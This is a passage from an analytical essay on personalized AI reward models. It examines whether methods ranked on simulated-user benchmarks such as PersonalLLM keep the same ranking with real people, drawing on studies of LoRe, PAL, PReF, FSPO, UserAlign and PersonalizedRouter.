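However, the users never chose among these explanations. Ma and colleagues scored each one by how much its wording overlapped with the user's review, and built the preference pairs from the same scores. A judge might pick the explanation that the user would like best and still be penalized because another one shared more words with the review. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which a profile-prompted judge reached 49.9 percent accuracy, but its labels also come from word overlap.

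Ma and colleagues also replaced each user's fitted numbers or examples with somebody else's. This changed the average overlap score of every trained method by at most 0.0008, when typical scores were between 0.15 and 0.27. The trained methods had therefore learned which explanations tend to resemble reviews, but hardly anything about the individual. Ma and colleagues' explanation is that the candidates were already personalized, because the model that wrote them had read the user's profile.

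The same swap gave a different result for PersonaJudge, whose labels are real people's judgements. It lowered accuracy by about four points on helpfulness, as already described, and by 2.8 points on harmlessness. Swapping the fitted weights of PRISM's participants would show whether Meta Reward Modeling also picks up something specific to each person. Another useful test would be to fit profiles to the choices of the participants whom Kirk and colleagues simulated from self-descriptions, and then swap the profiles.

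*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) extends LoRe by separating preferences shared across the population from those particular to each user, and its model predicts choices more accurately than LoRe. An experimenter could remove the individual part from such a model and measure how much worse it predicts Ana's choices.

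## Do results obtained on simulated users hold for real users?

In the few studies that tested the same methods on simulated and real users, the same method did best with both. Its lead was often smaller with real users, though, and the other methods often ranked in a different order. Other studies tested only the method that did best on simulated users with real people, so we don't know whether people would have ranked the remaining methods in the same order.

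### The comparison with ImageNet

Zollo and colleagues accept that their reward-model mixtures are unrealistic, but argue that progress on an artificial test can still be real progress, as it was with ImageNet. Dong and colleagues take a similar view, citing an argument that a simulation of people's preferences can help researchers develop better algorithms even if it is imperfect.

A simulation used to choose between methods only has to rank them correctly. Suppose method A predicts 95 percent of simulated users' choices and 66 percent of real users' choices, while method B predicts 90 and 63 percent. The simulation greatly overstates the accuracy of both methods, but a researcher who relied on it would still correctly choose A.

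Rankings of models on ImageNet have held up well on new pictures. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) compares models' results on the original test pictures and on newly collected ones. In one comparison, none of the top twelve models moved by more than one place. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that ImageNet is therefore a better guide to which model is best than to how accurate a model will be on other pictures.

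Even the rankings of models become less reliable as the pictures become less similar to ImageNet's. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) reports that models' ImageNet accuracy correlated at 0.99 with their accuracy on two close variants of ImageNet, but at only about 0.6 with their accuracy on sketches, artistic renditions and deliberately difficult photographs. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) finds that for four practical datasets, a model's average accuracy on other practical datasets predicted its performance better than its ImageNet accuracy did.

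PersonalLLM probably differs more from real use than one set of photographs differs from another, because models produced both its responses and its preferences, whereas people labelled ImageNet's photographs.

To confirm the analogy, researchers would have to run a range of methods on PersonalLLM's users and on real people, then compare the two rankings. They would need more than a few methods, because a random ranking of two has an even chance of being right, compared with a 1 in 120 chance for five. In the PRISM-X experiment, simulated and real users' overall preferences correlated at 0.98 to 0.99, but Kirk and colleagues tested only four chatbots.

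The comparison would also have to separate personalization from general quality. In one of Zollo and colleagues' experiments, a small chatbot, Llama 3 8B, read up to five responses from a simulated user's history before writing a new one. It scored best when it read the user's favourites. But reading the user's least favourite responses, labelled as favourites, also gave it a higher score than reading no examples. The researchers point out that all eight models that wrote the stored responses were stronger than the small chatbot, so it could improve by imitating any of them. A method can therefore do better on PersonalLLM without learning anything about the user.

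### LoRe on simulated and human choices

Bose and colleagues come closest to making the comparison needed for the ImageNet argument. They tested five reward models on PersonalLLM and on two sets of human choices, Reddit TL;DR and PRISM. Their own method, LoRe, learns a set of shared reward functions from many users' choices. It then keeps those functions fixed and uses a few examples from a new user to fit that user's weights on them.

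Two of the other models are also personalized. Variational Preference Learning (VPL) turns a user's past choices into a list of numbers, which the reward model takes as input along with the response. PAL gives each user an "ideal point" and scores a response by how close it is to that point. The remaining two models score a response the same way for every user. One is a standard reward model trained on everyone's choices, and the other is an existing reward model with no further training.

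The table gives the percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly, averaged over users in the training data and new users. The TL;DR figures are for 150 training examples per worker.

| Model | PersonalLLM (α = 0.001) | TL;DR | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 93.8 | 66.5 | 71.0 |
| VPL | 86.5 | 63.1 | 61.4 |
| Standard reward model | 86.4 | 63.7 | 62.5 |
| PAL | 85.7 | 64.1 | 64.9 |
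| No further training | 77.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |

LoRe scored highest on all three datasets, beating the standard reward model by 7.4 points on PersonalLLM, which uses simulated users, and by 2.8 on TL;DR and 8.5 on PRISM, which contain human choices. The model with no further training always scored lowest. The other three ranked, from best to worst, VPL, standard, PAL on PersonalLLM, but in the reverse order on TL;DR and PRISM.

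On PersonalLLM, those three models differ by less than a point, which is smaller than the typical variation between repeated runs. Still, PAL did worse than the standard model at all three values of α tested, and better on both human datasets. A researcher who used PersonalLLM to choose between VPL and PAL would have picked the one that was worse at predicting people. But PAL's advantage on PRISM came entirely from participants in the training data. With new participants, PAL predicted 59.0 percent of choices, compared with 61.0 percent for the standard model.

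Accuracy is much higher on PersonalLLM partly because its pairs, which set the best response against the worst, are easier than those in PRISM and TL;DR, where people often compared responses of similar quality. Even the model with no further training and no information about the PersonalLLM users predicted 77 percent of their choices.

PersonalLLM's users also never contradict themselves. If Ana acts on her settled taste only 85 percent of the time, even a perfect model of that taste will predict only 85 percent of her choices. By analogy with the reliability of survey answers, Dong and colleagues suggest that people's consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9. They warn that results from perfectly consistent users may not carry over to real ones.

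LoRe's similar leads on PersonalLLM and PRISM therefore represent very different reductions in errors. It removed 54 percent of the standard model's errors on PersonalLLM, compared with 23 percent on PRISM and 8 percent on TL;DR. The comparison is a little unfair to LoRe, since no method could remove the errors that come from people's inconsistency. LoRe's lead also depends on the settings. It was only 2.8 points on PersonalLLM at α = 0.1, and 5.6 points on TL;DR with 100 training examples per worker instead of 150.

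### When the method matches the simulator

LoRe has a built-in advantage on PersonalLLM because it scores responses with the same kind of weighted sum that defines the benchmark's users. If LoRe learns functions that closely approximate the ten reward models, it only has to find each new user's weights.

At α = 0.001, finding the weights is easy because nearly every user is a copy of one of the ten reward models. In principle, four well-chosen preference pairs are enough to identify which one, since four two-way choices have 16 possible outcomes. Bose and colleagues gave LoRe nine pairs for each new user.

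PAL's assumption suits a different kind of person. Suppose Ana wants one sentence about faith, and dislikes replies that have none or read like a sermon. An ideal point can represent her taste directly, which a weighted sum can't do if the underlying scores only rise or only fall as religious language increases. A benchmark full of people like Ana would favour PAL, and LoRe might lose its lead.

Researchers could test this with little computation by using PersonalLLM's stored scores. They could treat each response's ten scores as coordinates, give each simulated user an ideal point, and have the user choose the response closer to that point. If LoRe still won, the shared formula would explain less of its lead on the original benchmark.

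PRISM partly answers the objection, because its participants are real people. LoRe predicted 71.0 percent of new participants' choices, ten percentage points more than the standard model. If LoRe's success depended entirely on its match with PersonalLLM's simulated users, that lead should have disappeared. A weighted sum may therefore be a useful approximation of people's preferences, even though people don't form preferences by computing one.

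LoRe may also have performed best on PRISM because it is simple. With ten shared functions, it would have to fit about 47,000 numbers to the PRISM data, compared with about 2.4 million for VPL. Each participant supplied fewer than four examples on average, so a model with fewer numbers to fit was less likely to fit noise.

The answer is only partial because Cai and colleagues got a different result. When they tested LoRe on almost the same number of PRISM participants, it did worse than a standard reward model, and their own method beat the standard model by only about a point. LoRe's ten-point gain from fewer than four choices per person looks surprisingly large by comparison. The two groups may have divided the data or tuned the methods differently. Bose and colleagues also ran VPL and PAL largely with their original settings, which may not have suited the new data. Until someone explains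 the discrepancy, LoRe's result on PRISM is weak evidence that methods that do better on PersonalLLM also do better with real people.

### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues, who had no method of their own to promote, compared eight existing methods on the simulated users of PersonalLLM and P-SOUPS and on five TL;DR workers. The best on all three datasets was a shared reward model that learns both a list of numbers for each user and what users have in common. Training a separate reward model for each user came second overall.

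The agreement about the winner is encouraging, but all but one of the methods did about equally well on the human data from TL;DR. The exception, which showed a language model a user's most relevant past choices, performed close to chance. On the simulated datasets, where users disagree more, the gaps between methods were much larger, reaching 36 percent. A researcher who saw only those gaps would expect the choice of method to matter far more than it did for the five workers. However, the workers are an easy test because they were trained to apply the same criteria.

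The two simulated populations also gave different results for Group Preference Optimization (GPO), a method that learns from many users how to predict a new user's choices from a few examples. On PersonalLLM, GPO adapted to new users with 30 to 300 preference pairs almost as well as models trained on all of those users' data. On P-SOUPS, it failed to learn users' preferences, and more training data did not help. Part of the contrast may come from the difference between new and existing users, but testing on only one population could still have given a misleading picture of GPO.

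Dong and colleagues' warning about safety also depends on simulated users. They took a reward model that already performed well on safety and reasoning and trained it further on individual users' choices. Training on the simulated users in PersonalLLM and P-SOUPS made the model better at predicting their choices but lowered its safety and reasoning scores by up to 20 percent. Training on the real workers in TL;DR hardly changed those scores.

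Real people who disagree more strongly might cause the same loss, or the loss might come from peculiarities of the simulated users. For example, if PersonalLLM's unusual eighth user is a cost model with the wrong sign, training on its choices would teach a reward model to favour harmful text. A sign error can't explain the loss on P-SOUPS, whose users come from written preferences. A test with people who disagree about ordinary chatbot replies would help settle the question.

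### From written profiles to real people

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) trained a method called PReF on simulated users and then tried it on people. They simulated 84 users by prompting GPT-4o with profiles of the responses each user preferred. Each profile combined two traits, such as concise and humorous, chosen from seven pairs of opposites. PReF learned a shared set of reward functions from the simulated users' choices. For a new user, it fits weights on those functions and picks the questions that should narrow the weights down fastest.

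The researchers then recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer first made 15 choices, which PReF used to fit the weights, and then chose 15 times between GPT-4o's ordinary reply and a personalized revision of it. The volunteers preferred the revision 67 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 57 to 77 percent. With simulated users, PReF's replies had beaten unpersonalized ones 83 percent of the time after 10 choices and 85 percent after 20.

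Some volunteers almost always chose the personalized reply, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the seven pairs of traits may not have included any that mattered to the indifferent volunteers. If so, PReF could not have learned their tastes however many answers they gave, because its reward functions came from simulated users who lacked those tastes.

The volunteers didn't compare PReF with other personalization methods. On simulated users, PReF won slightly less often than VPL after five choices (77 against 78 percent) and slightly more often after ten (83 against 80 percent). PAL was far behind, at 59 percent after ten. Like LoRe, PReF has a built-in advantage on these simulated users, because they are defined by two separate traits and so suit a weighted sum. PAL did poorly on both simulated populations but came second on both sets of human choices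 in Bose and colleagues' tests.

A dataset's name can also make a simulated result look like a human one. Shenfeld and colleagues report that on PRISM, PReF's replies beat unpersonalized ones in 80 percent of comparisons after ten choices, while replies based on instructions that participants had written for an AI model did so in 62 percent. But a language model made the choices from participants' profiles, and a language model also judged the replies. The researchers did this because PReF needs many people to judge the same pair of replies, and PRISM's participants rarely did.

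Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, put more effort into making their simulated users useful for training. They used over a million simulated choices to train chatbots to write a reply that suits a user, based on a few of that user's past choices. For general questions, they wrote 1,500 profiles based on age, location and gender. They borrowed the idea from robotics that a robot trained in many varied simulations may cope better with the real world.

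Even when profiles were varied, vague ones led to contradictory choices. A user whose profile said nothing about diet might prefer a vegan cake in one pair and a steakhouse in another. When a profile didn't settle a choice, the researchers had a language model choose at random and add a detail to the profile that would justify the same choice in future. This reduced the randomness of repeated choices from roughly that of a 66–34 split to that of a 97–3 split. The researchers also regenerated training data when users disagreed too much, so that the chatbot could apply what it learned from one user to another.

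On simulated users, FSPO's replies won 82.6 percent of comparisons with the original chatbot's. In a study of 50 people from several continents, each of whom answered 11 questions, they won 68.2 percent. For both PReF and FSPO, the margin above 50 percent was only about half as large with people as in simulation.

It is unclear how much of FSPO's success with people came from personalization. On simulated users, a model trained with a standard method, apparently without information about individuals, beat the original chatbot 72.4 percent of the time. About two-thirds of FSPO's margin in simulation therefore required no personalization. The researchers didn't test that model on people, who might have liked it nearly as much as FSPO. Showing each person a reply personalized for somebody else would have been a useful control in both studies.

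In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on both simulated and real users. Their system generates 20 answers to a question such as "What should I cook for dinner tonight?", has the user compare some of them in pairs, and then picks one. Their own method, UserAlign, chooses informative pairs and rules out any taste that contradicts an earlier choice. A simpler method shows random pairs and fits weights to the choices at the end. They also tested picking one of the 20 answers at random.

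The methods were tested first on simulated users defined by a formula, then on GPT-4o-mini given short profiles, and finally on 960 people. Some of the people role-played someone described in a profile, while others followed their own tastes. People made 10 comparisons for food and 20 for images. The table shows how often each method's final pick beat the system's default answer.

| Method | Food, playing a profile | Food, own taste | Images, playing a profile | Images, own taste |
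|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserAlign | 89.2% | 85.8% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| Random pairs | 78.3% | 76.7% | 81.5% | 79.2% |
| Random pick | 44.2% | 43.8% | 46.9% | 42.3% |

The methods rank in the same order in every column as they did on simulated users. A random pick would be expected to do worst, so only the comparison between the other two methods is informative. UserAlign's lead was smaller when people followed their own tastes, and for images it was only 3.2 points, well within the margin of error.

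We might expect UserAlign's lead to be smaller with real users, because the method treats every choice as final. That works well when the user is a language model that nearly always gives the same answer when asked again. With a real person, one careless choice can rule out their true taste. The samples are too small to show that this is why the lead shrank, but it might shrink further with people who are tired or undecided.

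### Two kinds of simulated user and forty people

In *PersonalizedRouter*, Dai, Feng and You (2025) tested the same five routers on two kinds of simulated user and on people. Each router chooses which of ten language models should answer a question. Their own router, PersonalizedRouter, learns each user's preferences, while the other four ignore who the user is.

In the first kind of simulation, a user's score for an answer is a weighted difference between its measured quality and its cost. One user might put 80 percent of the weight on cost, and another might care only about quality. These users are simpler than reward-model mixtures, but like them reduce a person to a set of weights. In the second kind, a language model plays the person described in a short profile, such as an engineer who likes direct answers or a literature enthusiast who likes eloquent ones, and picks the best of ten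 answers.

Dai and colleagues ran each simulation with nine users and again with at least 1,000. They also asked 40 people to pick their favourite among ten answers to each of 80 questions. The table shows how the routers ranked.

| Router | 9 weighted users | 1,000 weighted users | 9 profiles | 1,200 profile users | 40 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalizedRouter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
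| RouterDC | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| GraphRouter | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| FrugalGPT | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| HybridLLM | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

Profiles were the better guide to the human ranking in the small simulations, where they matched it exactly, but in the large simulations only the weighted users matched it. HybridLLM rose from last place to second when the researchers went from nine profiles to 200, each combined with three judge models and two sets of instructions. The choice of profiles, judges and instructions therefore affected the ranking at least as much as the choice between weights and profiles.

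Some of the matches may also be due to chance, since GraphRouter beat FrugalGPT by only 35.7 to 35.0 percent with people. The weighted users did a different task from the 40 people, who were asked to pick their favourite answer rather than to weigh its quality against its cost.

PersonalizedRouter always came first, but the simulations overstated its lead. It beat the next-best router by 10 to 60 percent on simulated users and by 6 percent with real users. Its win on simulated users was not surprising, because they were designed to differ from one another and it was the only router that could adapt to individuals.

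PersonalizedRouter, LoRe and UserAlign were each tested by the researchers who proposed them. A new method that beat the alternatives on simulated users but did worse than them with real people would be harder to publish, so published studies probably make simulated results look more reliable than they are.

Other researchers limit what they conclude from simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 language models simulating users on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users volunteered more information, complained less when things went wrong, and often gave higher ratings than the people did. The paper argues that success with a simulator shows only that a system can handle that simulator, and that claims about people need separate tests. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), which evaluates a personalized research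 assistant, treats simulated users as "necessary but insufficient checks" before a study with real ones.

There is better evidence that success on simulated users is insufficient for success with real users than that it is necessary. PAL did not beat a standard reward model on PersonalLLM, but it did better than the standard model on both sets of human choices. A team that required every method to beat the standard model on PersonalLLM before trying it on people would have rejected PAL.
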